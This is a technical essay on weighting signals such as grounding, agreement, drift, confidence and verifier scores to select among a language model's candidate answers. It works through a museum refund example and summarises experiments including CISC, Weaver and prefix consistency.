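Suppose a visitor asks how long after buying a museum ticket they can get a refund. The system has five candidate answers and a copy of the refund rules, which say 14 days. In this example, a candidate's agreement score is the share of the other four that give the same answer. Weights are listed in the order α, β, γ.

| Candidate | Grounding | Agreement | Drift | Trust (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Trust (0.5, 1, 0.5) | Trust (1, 1, 1) |
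| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: "30 days" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B: "30 days" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.60** | **0.70** |
| C: "30 days" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D: "14 days" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | **0.775** | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| E: "45 days" | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The "30 days" candidates have some grounding because the rules support other details in them, such as where to apply. Candidate E is the most fluent, so selecting by fluency would return "45 days", while a majority vote would return "30 days".

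With the weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), candidate D scores 0.9 + 0 − 0.125 = 0.775 and wins. Swapping the weights on grounding and agreement makes candidate B the winner, with 0.15 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.60. In general, D beats B when:

0.6α > 0.5β + 0.15γ

With equal weights, B beats D by 0.65 to 0.60. Without the drift term, D would win by 0.90 to 0.80.

The other rules also disagree:

- A veto at a grounding of 0.5 leaves only D.
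- A veto at 0.25 leaves B and D. B wins if the system still counts its agreement with the rejected candidates A and C. If the system recalculates agreement among the survivors, B and D tie.
- A TrustScore-style table puts D first because the rules support it and contradict the others.
- With BSDetector's weights, and agreement in place of consistency, D cannot win. Its highest possible score is 0.30, while B scores at least 0.35.

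Now suppose the museum has extended the period to 30 days since the copy of the rules was made. The weights (1, 0.5, 0.5) now select the wrong answer, and (0.5, 1, 0.5) select the right one. The gap in trust between candidates B and D is 0.275 in both cases, so it doesn't indicate which choice is correct.

New weights would not solve this problem, because none of the three signals measures whether the document is still valid. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes a similar case, where a policy changes from 30 days to 60 and both versions match the question about equally well. Xu's system, which ranks documents rather than answers, adds a freshness score that halves every 30 days and drops to 0.05 outside the document's period of validity. In the refund example, halving every grounding score because the source is old would make "30 days" win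 under the weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), by 0.35 to 0.325. But an old rule may still be in force, so a recorded period of validity is more useful than age alone.

### When a large weight has little effect

A signal's effect on the choice between two candidates is its weight multiplied by the difference between their values for that signal. If all the candidates have the same value, the signal doesn't affect the choice, whatever its weight.

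Xu's experiment gives documents a bonus for links to other documents, but this term was almost inactive. The bonus cannexceed 0.3 and its weight is 0.15, so it can add at most 0.045 to a score. The collection of 258 items had only 11 such links. Removing the bonus left accuracy at 61.7%.

GT-MCP's grounding term may have a similar problem. Nearly all the answers GT-MCP selected had a grounding index below about 0.2. If the rejected candidates scored similarly, the grounding indices of two candidates would usually differ by less than 0.2. Agreement scores can vary much more, so the trust score would depend mostly on agreement when α equals β.

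The drift term could have almost no effect or dominate the combined score. The published formula usually gives small values, but a value like the 27.63 that Jamshidi and colleagues report would outweigh the other two signals unless γ were tiny.

Signals with different ranges need rescaling before they are weighted. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores the work of coding agents, which use a language model to edit and test software. Two of its four signals run from 0 to 100 and two from 0 to 1, so it multiplies the second two by 100. Without this step, the signal with the largest weight, 0.35, could add at most 0.35 points to the combined score, while one with a weight of 0.20 could add up to 20.

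Signals scaled to the same range can still vary by different amounts, since one may use the whole range while another stays near 0.1. A common solution is to divide each signal by its standard deviation. For a selector, this should be the typical standard deviation among candidates for the same question, measured over many questions. Rescaling with only one question's candidates is risky because it exaggerates trivial differences. For example, grounding scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 would end up far apart.

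### Log-odds weights for independent voters

For votes, probability theory gives the best weights if the voters err independently. Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely in advance. If a voter is right with probability p, their vote is p / (1 − p) times as likely when the answer they chose is right as when it is wrong. These ratios multiply across independent voters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has this weight:

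weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Voter's accuracy | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

One voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03. If the first voter disagrees with the five, the first voter's answer should win, but it has only about a 54% chance of being right. Adding a sixth 60% voter to the group would raise its total to 2.43 and reverse the result. If all the voters are equally accurate, and right more than half the time, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

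Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, extend this to questions with more than two answers and to responses that also have a quality score. The score comes from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. If q is the chance that one response is right and m is the number of possible answers, the weight of a response is:

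weight = ln(q(m − 1) / (1 − q)) + ln(P(score | right) / P(score | wrong))

With two possible answers, the first term equals the earlier formula. If q is 0.3, this term is −0.85 with two possible answers but +1.35 with ten. With ten, a response that is probably wrong can still be evidence for its answer, because the model's errors are spread over nine alternatives. This assumes all the wrong answers are equally likely, so the formula is unreliable when most errors give the same wrong answer.

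The second term depends on how much more often a score occurs with right responses than with wrong ones. Suppose 10% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones get a low score. A low score then contributes ln(0.1 / 0.6), or −1.79.

The first term is the same for every response to a question, but it still affects the result because the rule adds up the weights of all the responses with the same answer. Suppose one answer has two responses with a second term of 0.2 each, and another has one response with a second term of 0.5. On the second term alone, the second answer wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If the first term adds 0.3 to each response, the first answer wins by 1.0 to 0.8. A higher estimate of the model's reliability therefore gives the number of votes more influence.

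To set these weights, Kuang and colleagues used a collection of responses already marked right or wrong. They also tried a simpler version with only one number to learn:

weight = logit(score) − logit(b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here b is a break-even score, chosen by trying many values and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy. The best weighting curve varied greatly with the answering model and the scoring model, so weights that suit one pair of models may not suit another.

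### Shared errors and close decisions

Adding log-odds weights exaggerates the evidence when voters make the same mistakes. If the five 60% voters always gave the same answer, their combined weight should be 0.41, the weight of a single voter, not 2.03. The formula for effective votes gives a rough correction when voters' errors only partly overlap. With an average error correlation of 0.44, five voters count as about 1.8, which reduces their combined weight to 0.73.

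In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) measured an extreme case with GPT-4o mini on 190 hard mathematics problems. One response was right 64.1% of the time, and the majority of 17 was right 63.9%. If errors had been independent across questions, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time. Under the two-answer formula, 17 agreeing responses would have a combined weight of 9.9, or odds of about 19,000 to one. Those odds would be badly misleading, because the majority was no more reliable than a single response.

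A voter's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much weight its vote should get in close decisions. Shu took panels of seven responses and replaced one vote with the verdict of another model, which can change the majority only if the original result was four votes to three. On programming problems, GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts were right 87.0% of the time overall but only 35.7% of the time in these close cases. The overall accuracy gives a log-odds weight of 1.90, while the accuracy in close cases gives −0.59. There were only 14 close cases, from nine problems, so the second weight is very uncertain.

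By contrast, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked GPT-4o mini's mathematics answers, it was right 86.1% of the time overall and 86.4% in the close cases. Replacing one vote with its verdict raised accuracy in those cases by 24.2 percentage points.

Shu's main test counts each vote only as right or wrong, which a real selector cannot know. When Shu used the actual mathematics answers instead, one harmful effect shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 0.9, too little to distinguish from chance. The benefit from DeepSeek-V4-Flash remained large, at 15.0 points, although Shu measured it over a wider set of close votes. Measuring a signal's accuracy on the decisions it could change is still worthwhile before setting its weight.

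### Counting one signal twice

Hu and colleagues found that two of the three signals in an older version of their score measure the same thing. That version averages confidence, agreement and consistency with equal weights, but agreement and consistency come from the same five yes-or-no verdicts. Consistency is the share of verdicts that match the first one, and agreement is the share that give the more common answer. If consistency is p, agreement is always the larger of p and 1 − p.

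| Verdicts matching the first, including itself | Consistency | Agreement | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When the first verdict is in the majority, the two signals are equal, so the same evidence gets two-thirds of the total weight. When the first verdict is in the minority, the signals offset each other, so their sum is the same whether all four other verdicts contradict it or one supports it.

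Hu and colleagues compared this score with alternatives. Each score decided which updates a small model learned from, and the model then answered school mathematics problems:

- confidence alone: 71.7% correct
- an independent checker alone: 72.6%
- the older score with the duplicated signal: 72.9%
- confidence and the independent checker together: 73.8%

This is only weak evidence that double counting does harm. The best combination removes the duplicate and adds the independent checker, so the checker's new information may explain the whole gain. The 0.9-point difference between the last two scores is about 12 of the 1,319 test questions, and Hu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The experiment also measures a model's accuracy after training, not how well a score chooses among answers.

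GT-MCP has a less obvious overlap between agreement and grounding. Agreement has its own term, but accepted claims also gain weight in grounding when at least two models agree on them. Setting β to zero would therefore not remove the influence of agreement. Grounding and drift overlap too, since both can penalize a candidate for correcting an earlier mistake.

Designers can look for such overlaps by measuring how strongly the signals correlate across candidate answers to the same question. Learned weights can partly correct for an overlap. But if two signals are identical, any split of their combined weight gives the same score, so the individual weights are arbitrary.

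### Negative weights

Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights for responses with low quality scores were often negative. A negative weight makes a response count against its own answer. Suppose three responses say "30 days" with scores of 0.2 each, and one says "14 days" with a score of 0.5. If the rule adds the raw scores, "30 days" wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If it first subtracts a break-even score of 0.3 from each response's score, "30 days" gets −0.3 and "14 days" wins with +0.2.

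If every answer has a negative total, the rule still returns the one closest to zero. In Kuang and colleagues' model, an answer that none of the responses gave would have a total of zero, so a negative total means the answer is less likely to be correct than an unmentioned one. A system could therefore abstain when every total is negative.

Shu describes this finding as a negative weight on the scoring model itself and suggests that such a weight might cancel errors the scoring model shares with the answering model, but did not test this with a process reward model. Kuang and colleagues' result does not need this explanation, because high scores still count in an answer's favor and only low scores count against it, as expected from a useful scoring model.

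A signal can still deserve a negative weight if it helps to correct another. For example, many confidence measures rise with the length of a response. If length is unrelated to correctness, subtracting some multiple of it can make the confidence measure more accurate. Length then has a negative weight even though long answers are no more likely to be wrong. GT-MCP allows only positive values for α, β and γ, so its calibration can reduce the weight of an unhelpful term but cannot reverse a term that tends to be higher for wrong answers.

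### Weights of zero

Tuning sometimes removes a signal altogether. Xu's score for ranking documents combines four signals, with these weights before and after tuning:

| Signal | Hand-set weight | Tuned weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the question | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Freshness | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Confidence in the document | 0.25 | 0 |
| Links to other documents | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Xu tried every set of weights that added up to one, in steps of 0.1, on half the questions, then tested the best set on the other half. Accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 62.0% for the hand-set weights, a difference of two questions out of about 70. Xu chose from 286 sets of weights, so some probably did well on the first half by luck.

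Accuracy on all the questions rose from 61.7% to 66.7% when the confidence signal was removed and the ratios of the other hand-set weights were left unchanged, which is stronger evidence against the signal. Xu attributes the improvement to confidence having favored authoritative but older documents. Including confidence may also have lowered accuracy by counting age twice, because confidence fades with age at the same rate as freshness. Unlike freshness, confidence does not account for whether a document was valid on the date in question.

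Removing the links signal from the original score had no effect, yet tuning gave it a weight of 0.3. Xu concludes that the original weight was too low. A simpler explanation is that the weights had to add up to one, and because the links signal hardly varied, it could take the leftover weight without harming the results.

A signal may also get zero weight because of the questions used for tuning. Drift would get no useful weight if the questions were isolated, and a signal that detects tampering might get none if the set contained no attacks. Removing either signal for that reason would be a mistake in a system that has to handle long conversations or attackers.

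### Equal, hand-set and learned weights

Research on prediction in psychology suggests that exact weights often matter less than people expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights can predict new cases about as well as fitted ones, and sometimes better. The signals must share a common scale, and a higher value on each must indicate a better answer. Equal weights avoid the error that fitted weights pick up from chance patterns in the sample used to set them.

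Correlation between the signals helps to explain this. Suppose two signals have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If one is given twice the weight of the other, the combined score has a correlation of 0.98 with the equal-weight score. The two scores will usually rank candidates in almost the same order.

If the signals have a correlation of −0.5, the figure falls to 0.87. Weights therefore matter more when signals conflict, as grounding and agreement do in the refund example. A trust score is most useful in these cases, because a selector can use it to reject a majority answer that the evidence does not support. Dawes's argument is less reassuring for a selector than for a formula that predicts students' grades.

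The score that Sahoo and colleagues built for coding agents depended more on which signals it included than on small changes to their weights. They chose the weights by searching in steps of 0.05 on 278 runs from ten tasks. Changing any one weight by 0.05 lowered the chance that a successful run outscored a failed one by at most 0.6 percentage points, while removing a signal lowered it by 1.6 to 3.7 points.

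The signal with the largest weight was the least accurate by itself. On the main set of runs, it ranked a successful run above a failed one 65.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% to 72.8% for the other three. But removing it from the combined score hurt performance on the tuning set more than removing any other signal, probably because it added information the others lacked. A signal's accuracy by itself is therefore a poor basis for setting its weight.

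Average results can hide changes in individual choices. Starting from equal weights in the refund example, raising α from 1 to 1.1 changes the selected answer from "30 days" to "14 days". Varying each weight slightly and counting how often the selected answer changes can test for this sensitivity. If the answer changes often, the choices depend on more precision than the weights have.

Hand-set weights are reasonable when there are few labelled examples or when the designer has a clear priority, such as never letting agreement outweigh a trusted document. Equal weights are a good baseline once the signals are rescaled. Learning the weights can show that a signal is redundant or harmful, but it requires examples that resemble the questions and failures the system will face. The learned weights also depend on what the designer counts as success.

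Jamshidi and colleagues describe how to calibrate GT-MCP's weights, along with five other settings, on simulated attacks. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the selected candidate the same or suddenly replaces it, so methods that follow a smooth slope towards the best setting do not work. They suggest searching over a grid or using other methods that only compare results. The search minimizes the total of four penalties:

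- unsafe, unsupported or attacker-influenced answers
- distance from an ideal version of the conversation, multiplied by a setting called μ
- drift
- each use of the recovery procedure

None of these penalties directly counts wrong answers. The drift penalty may favor a larger γ even where drift is a poor sign of error. The search also calibrates μ, which doesn't affect which candidate is chosen, so it could lower the total just by making μ as small as possible, without improving any answers.

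Jamshidi and colleagues give no values for α, β or γ in their description of the method or the experimental setup. Without these values, readers cannot tell whether GT-MCP would choose "14 days" or "30 days" in the refund example, or whether it behaves more like a document check or a majority vote.

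## Whether combined scores choose better: the experiments

A fair test of a combined score measures computation as well as correct picks, because the computation used to score every candidate could instead be used to generate more candidates for a majority vote.

On ordinary questions with no attacker, combined rules usually beat a plain majority vote. The gain is about one percentage point when the extra signal is the model's own confidence. It can be much larger when other models check the answers, but the checking often takes more compute than writing the answers.

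### Votes weighted by the model's own confidence

A plain vote counts a response that the model doubts as much as one it is sure of. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a weighted vote, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), to make use of the difference:

1. Draw several responses and ask the same model for a confidence score c for each one.
2. Turn the scores into weights: weightᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ exp(cⱼ / T).
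3. Add up the weights of the responses that give the same answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

T controls how much the confidence matters. If T is very large, the weights are almost equal and CISC becomes a plain vote. If T is close to zero, the most confident response gets nearly all the weight. Suppose three responses to the refund question give "30 days" with a confidence of 0.6 each, and two give "14 days" with 0.9 each. At T = 1, "30 days" wins with 53% of the weight. At T = 0.5, "14 days" wins with 55%.

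Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. They used about 17,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks). They drew 30 responses per question, then repeatedly took random sets of five or ten and applied CISC and a plain vote to each set. The table shows how much CISC raised accuracy over a plain vote on the same responses, and how many responses the plain vote needed to match CISC with ten.

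| Confidence measure | Gain with 5 responses | Gain with 10 responses | Plain votes needed to match CISC with 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |
| Mean probability of the text | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 1.1% would raise a plain vote's accuracy from 70% to about 70.8%. With P(True) and ten responses, the gain ranged from 0.6% on GSM8K to 2.0% on MATH.

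The saving in responses and the gain in accuracy are two measures of the same small gap. The saving sounds more impressive because, after the first few samples, a plain vote improves so slowly that it needs many more responses to gain one point.

Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used the weights only where the plain vote was tied, they still gained 1.3% with five responses and 0.7% with ten. When they dropped the vote and returned the most confident response, accuracy was lower than with plain voting, by 1.9% with five responses and 4.5% with ten.

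The weights also need tuning. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and confidence measure, using a tenth of the questions. With T left at 1, weighting by stated confidence from 0 to 100 was 1.4% worse than a plain vote with ten responses and 2.6% worse with 30. If the formula uses the scores on their original scale, a response rated 95 gets about 148 times the weight of one rated 90, so the number of responses that agree has almost no effect.

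In this form, CISC adds a prompt of about 20 tokens after each response and generates one more token. A gain of one percentage point therefore takes very little extra computation, provided the system keeps the model's computations for the text it has already processed. P(True) also requires access to token probabilities.

### When rating the answers costs more than writing them

Rating each answer takes much more compute if the model writes out its reasoning first. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rating in *VecCISC* and tried to rate fewer responses. VecCISC groups the responses by answer, then uses embeddings to cluster similar lines of reasoning within each group. The model rates only one response from each cluster.

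Petullo and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows their results averaged over the five models, using the best-performing version of VecCISC.

| Questions | Majority vote | CISC | VecCISC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 73.6% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
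| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 56.6% | 56.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 40.0% | 40.7% | 40.9% |

Over all 25 combinations of model and question set, the vote averaged 67.5%, CISC 68.2% and VecCISC 68.3%. VecCISC's largest gain over the vote was 1.8 points, and in one combination there was no gain. Many of the differences are tiny. On a set of 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.3 points is three questions.

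Petullo and colleagues estimate that the ratings account for 77% of all tokens. This kind of weighted vote therefore uses about four times as many tokens as a plain vote over the same responses. The experiment doesn't show whether using the extra tokens to generate more responses would work better, because the plain vote always had 20 responses.

The paper's headline saving of 47% of all tokens is also too high. VecCISC used about a third fewer tokens for rating than CISC. If rating takes 77% of the total, that saves about a quarter of all tokens.

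### Weighting answers by whether they come back

Confidence measures may be less useful for weighting votes with newer reasoning models. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence measures with their own signal, prefix consistency, on five such models and four sets of hard science and mathematics problems. To compute prefix consistency, the system cuts off the last quarter of a response, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether the answer is the same.

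The table shows how often each signal ranked a right response above a wrong one for the same problem, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and problem set. Guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Right above wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix consistency | 69% |
| P(True) | 57% |
| Token confidence near the end of the response | 57% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 53% |
| Self-certainty | 51% |

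Prefix consistency was the best signal in 15 of the 20 combinations. For one model, Ministral3-14B, self-certainty was worse than guessing on all four problem sets, scoring between 32% and 41%. Giving more weight to that model's responses with high self-certainty would favor wrong answers.

The signal works because right answers recur more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, right answers recurred 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. If both endings give the same answer, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each answer gets a smaller weight, one-eighth in the version that generally did best on the hardest problems.

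Iwase and colleagues prove that this can rescue a right answer that would lose a plain vote. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each response is right with probability p. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. When the two endings differ, both answers get the same weight, so those cases cancel out. With enough responses, the right answer wins if:

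p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W, which is the same as p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

If right answers come back 66% of the time and wrong answers 22%, the right answer wins when p is above about 25%, while a plain vote needs p above 50%. For Nemotron2-9B on the same problems, the rates were 45% and 37.5%, so p would have to exceed about 45%. These thresholds use average rates and are probably too low for hard problems, because Iwase and colleagues found that right answers come back less often on harder problems, while the rate for wrong answers changes much less.

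The methods were compared at equal numbers of generated tokens, counting those in the new endings. Prefix consistency reached almost the full accuracy of a plain vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case and 21 times fewer at best.

As with CISC, these savings correspond to small differences in accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, a single response was right 33.8% of the time, and the plain vote levelled off at 50.0%. The vote needed about 107,000 tokens to reach 48.4% and 2.5 million to reach 49.8%. Prefix consistency reached 49.8% with about a twentieth as many tokens, but the saving would be far smaller at a target of 48.4%.

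Weighting by prefix consistency saved few or no tokens where a single response was already nearly as accurate as the vote. With Nemotron3-30B on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, it used more tokens than a plain vote. Stopping the plain vote early, once one answer had a clear lead, used far fewer.

The vote also includes the new endings, which can introduce a right answer that none of the original responses gave. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having better candidates rather than from choosing better among them.

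### Votes weighted by a separate verifier

A verifier is a model that scores answers written by another model. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a small answer-writing model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a seven-billion-parameter verifier trained to check the steps of mathematical solutions. It tested several rules for choosing an answer on two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of science questions, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. The last column estimates the computation for one mathematics problem, in trillions of operations.

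| Method | Responses | Average accuracy | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single response | 1 | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote | 5 | 53.0% | 9.1 |
| Majority vote | 25 | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 5 | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 25 | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Verifier-guided writing, then a plain vote | 5 | 63.1% | 290.2 |

Weighting votes with the verifier raised accuracy over a plain vote by 1.5 points with five responses and by 3.2 points with 25. At this scale, though, generating more responses was a better use of computation than adding a verifier, because a plain vote over 25 responses was more accurate than a weighted vote over five and used less computation.

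The answer is less clear when more computation is available. A weighted vote over 25 responses takes as much computation as a plain vote over about 140, but the main results don't include a plain vote of that size. Going from five votes to 25 added 3.2 points, and further votes usually add less, so the verifier may well be the better choice once the gains level off.

The benefit also varied by task. With 25 responses, the weights raised accuracy by 4.0 points on MATH, the source of the verifier's training data, by 3.2 points on commonsense questions, and by only 0.2 points on the logic puzzles. With five responses, they lowered accuracy on the puzzles from 54.6% to 51.4%. The puzzle results are the least certain because there were only 100 puzzles.

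The method in the bottom row, which gives the paper its name, was the most accurate because it produces better candidates, not because it chooses better among them. The verifier accepts or rejects steps as the model writes, and a plain vote then picks from the finished answers.

Another comparison in the same paper shows that relying on a verifier alone can be risky. Fadeeva and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly kept the partial solutions with the highest step scores. Returning the top-scoring solution gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, below the 47.9% for a single unguided response. A majority vote over the finished solutions from the same kind of search gave 57.0% with almost the same computation, because it limited the damage from wrong solutions that scored well.

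### Pooling many weak verifiers

The largest gains over a majority vote come from combining many verifiers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 responses per question. Their system, Weaver, combines scores from up to 33 open models, some trained to score responses and others prompted to judge them.

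| Rule | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU (college subjects) | MMLU-Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First response | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| One highly ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
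| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver beat the majority vote by 15.5 points and closed about four-fifths of the gap between the vote and the oracle. The plain average of ten reward models did worse than the vote. Whether combining signals improved selection therefore depended on how the system combined them.

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and estimates how reliable each verifier is, mostly without knowing the right answers. It does this by looking at how often pairs of verifiers approve the same response. Suppose 60% of responses are right. One verifier approves 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, and another approves 70% and 40%. If they err independently, both will approve this share of all responses:

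0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.384

Weaver finds the reliability figures that best fit how often each pair agrees, then uses them to calculate the probability that each response is right. It returns the response with the highest probability.

This doesn't need a large labelled set, but it still uses some correct answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for about 1% of the test questions to estimate the share of correct responses and set the thresholds. They also excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. Someone with a new kind of question might have no labelled examples for this screening.

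The results were sensitive to these choices. Weaver's average fell to 79.4% when it kept every verifier and to 79.0% when it used a fixed threshold instead of a tuned one. The paper is inconsistent about how many labels the full result needs. One table gives 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, while another gives 87.5% for both. Even the lowest of these figures is almost seven points above majority vote, so the advantage is real, but a 15.5-point advantage is close to the best case.

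With all 33 verifiers and 100 responses, Weaver makes 3,300 checks for each question, while a plain vote makes none. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it may do less well on questions from elsewhere.

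Weaver scores each response separately and gives no credit for matching other responses. Its success is therefore evidence for combining several independent checks, but not for including an agreement score.

### A judge's ranking compared with the vote

A single judge can also beat the vote. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a language model ranked eight candidates per question. Returning its top choice was more accurate than a majority vote over the same candidates on all five benchmarks:

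- MMLU-Pro: 4.3 points
- GPQA: 5.9 points
- MedXpertQA (medical questions): 7.9 points
- Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam: 4.7 points
- MuSR (reasoning about short stories): 10.6 points

The judge helped most on questions where some candidates were correct but most were wrong. On those questions, its top choice did better than the majority vote in 54.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. When most candidates were correct, the vote did better in 17.6% of cases and the judge did better in 8.7%.

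The judge has a net advantage of 30 percentage points on questions where the right answer is outnumbered, while the vote has a net advantage of about nine points where the right answer has a majority. If these differences stayed the same as the mix of questions changed, the judge would be more accurate overall once the right answer was outnumbered in more than about 23% of the questions with a right candidate. A system that mostly gets easy questions could therefore lose accuracy by replacing its vote with a judge.

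The same paper tested rules that combine a candidate's share of the vote with its place in the judge's ranking. These also beat the plain vote. Under such a rule, a popular wrong answer can lose if the judge ranks it low enough.

Results from Komiyama and colleagues are less favorable to judges. They had models judge their own answers to two years of AIME problems, seeing all five answers in a pool at once. With one model, the vote was right 88.8% and 92.9% of the time, and the judge 88.1% and 92.3%. With another, the vote was right 76.7% and 80.0% of the time, and the judge 72.9% and 80.4%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the judge's extra work did not measurably improve accuracy.

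The type of question may explain much of the difference. Wrong answers can spread across AIME's thousand possible answers, which helps majority vote, while the five benchmarks where the judge did well use a short list of options.

Whether overturning the majority vote helps also depends on how strong the judge is. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, overturning the vote lowered accuracy when small models judged their own answers and raised it when a much larger model was the judge.

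When the candidates come from several models, a gain over majority vote can also overstate how well a rule chooses between answers. Much of what a trained selector learns may be which model is most reliable, which would explain why the selector in *Wavering Oracles* barely beat the best single model.

### Better warnings without better choices

Some combined scores detect errors well but hardly improve the choice of answer, as Chen and Mueller found with BSDetector.

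Kaihua Ding found a similar split when comparing signals on 50 GPQA questions. Ding ranked the answers by each of several signals and averaged the ranks. The combined score correlated with correctness at 0.30, compared with 0.31 for agreement alone, so combining the signals did not improve the ordering. But it cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13.

This is possible because calibration depends on the size of the scores, while choosing depends only on their order. If every answer's score is 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 improves calibration without changing which answer comes first. The result is also imprecise. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.54, so a larger test could find that the combined score orders answers somewhat better or worse.

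Ding's test compared answers to different questions, so it measured error detection. It did not measure how well the combined score would choose among answers to the same question.

The same signal can be much more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied repeated runs of four models acting as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by zero to two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the tasks.

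With GPT-5, requiring all five runs to agree gave 90.2% accuracy on the 48% of tasks that passed. The filter withholds answers without correcting any, and for every 100 tasks it leaves about 43 right answers, five wrong ones and 52 tasks with no answer.

### Grounding, agreement and drift together

None of these experiments tests the kind of trust score that Jamshidi and colleagues use in GT-MCP. No study outside GT-MCP appears to test grounding, agreement and drift together. GT-MCP's experiment counted successful attacks, not correct answers.

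The closest experiments combine two of the three signals, or one of them with something else. *LOGIC* (2026), a benchmark on changes to aircraft electrical systems, includes a rule that combines evidence with agreement. A model selects the items that a request seems to refer to. The rule keeps a selected item if the wording of the request supports it or if at least two of three models chose it. An item with no evidence can therefore pass if two models make the same mistake. The rule can remove wrong items, but it can't add a right one that the first model missed.

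For free-text answers, *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) combines agreement in meaning with optional weights, such as the probability of each response. Its score has no grounding or drift term. TrustScore checks evidence, but only to rate single answers.

The verifier experiments are the closest guide to what grounding might add, because a document check, like a verifier, can favor a right answer that most candidates contradict. But the verifiers that did best were models trained or prompted to judge whole solutions, mostly in mathematics and science. GT-MCP instead uses an entailment model to check short claims against the earlier conversation. It could do better than those verifiers when the conversation contains the answer, but otherwise it has little evidence to check claims against.

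The gains from larger pools may not carry over to GT-MCP either, because it has three candidates per turn, while Weaver had 100 and most of the other tests had between five and 25. With three candidates, it is less likely that any of them is right, and a vote often ends in a three-way tie. A second signal could help break those ties, as it did in CISC with five responses.

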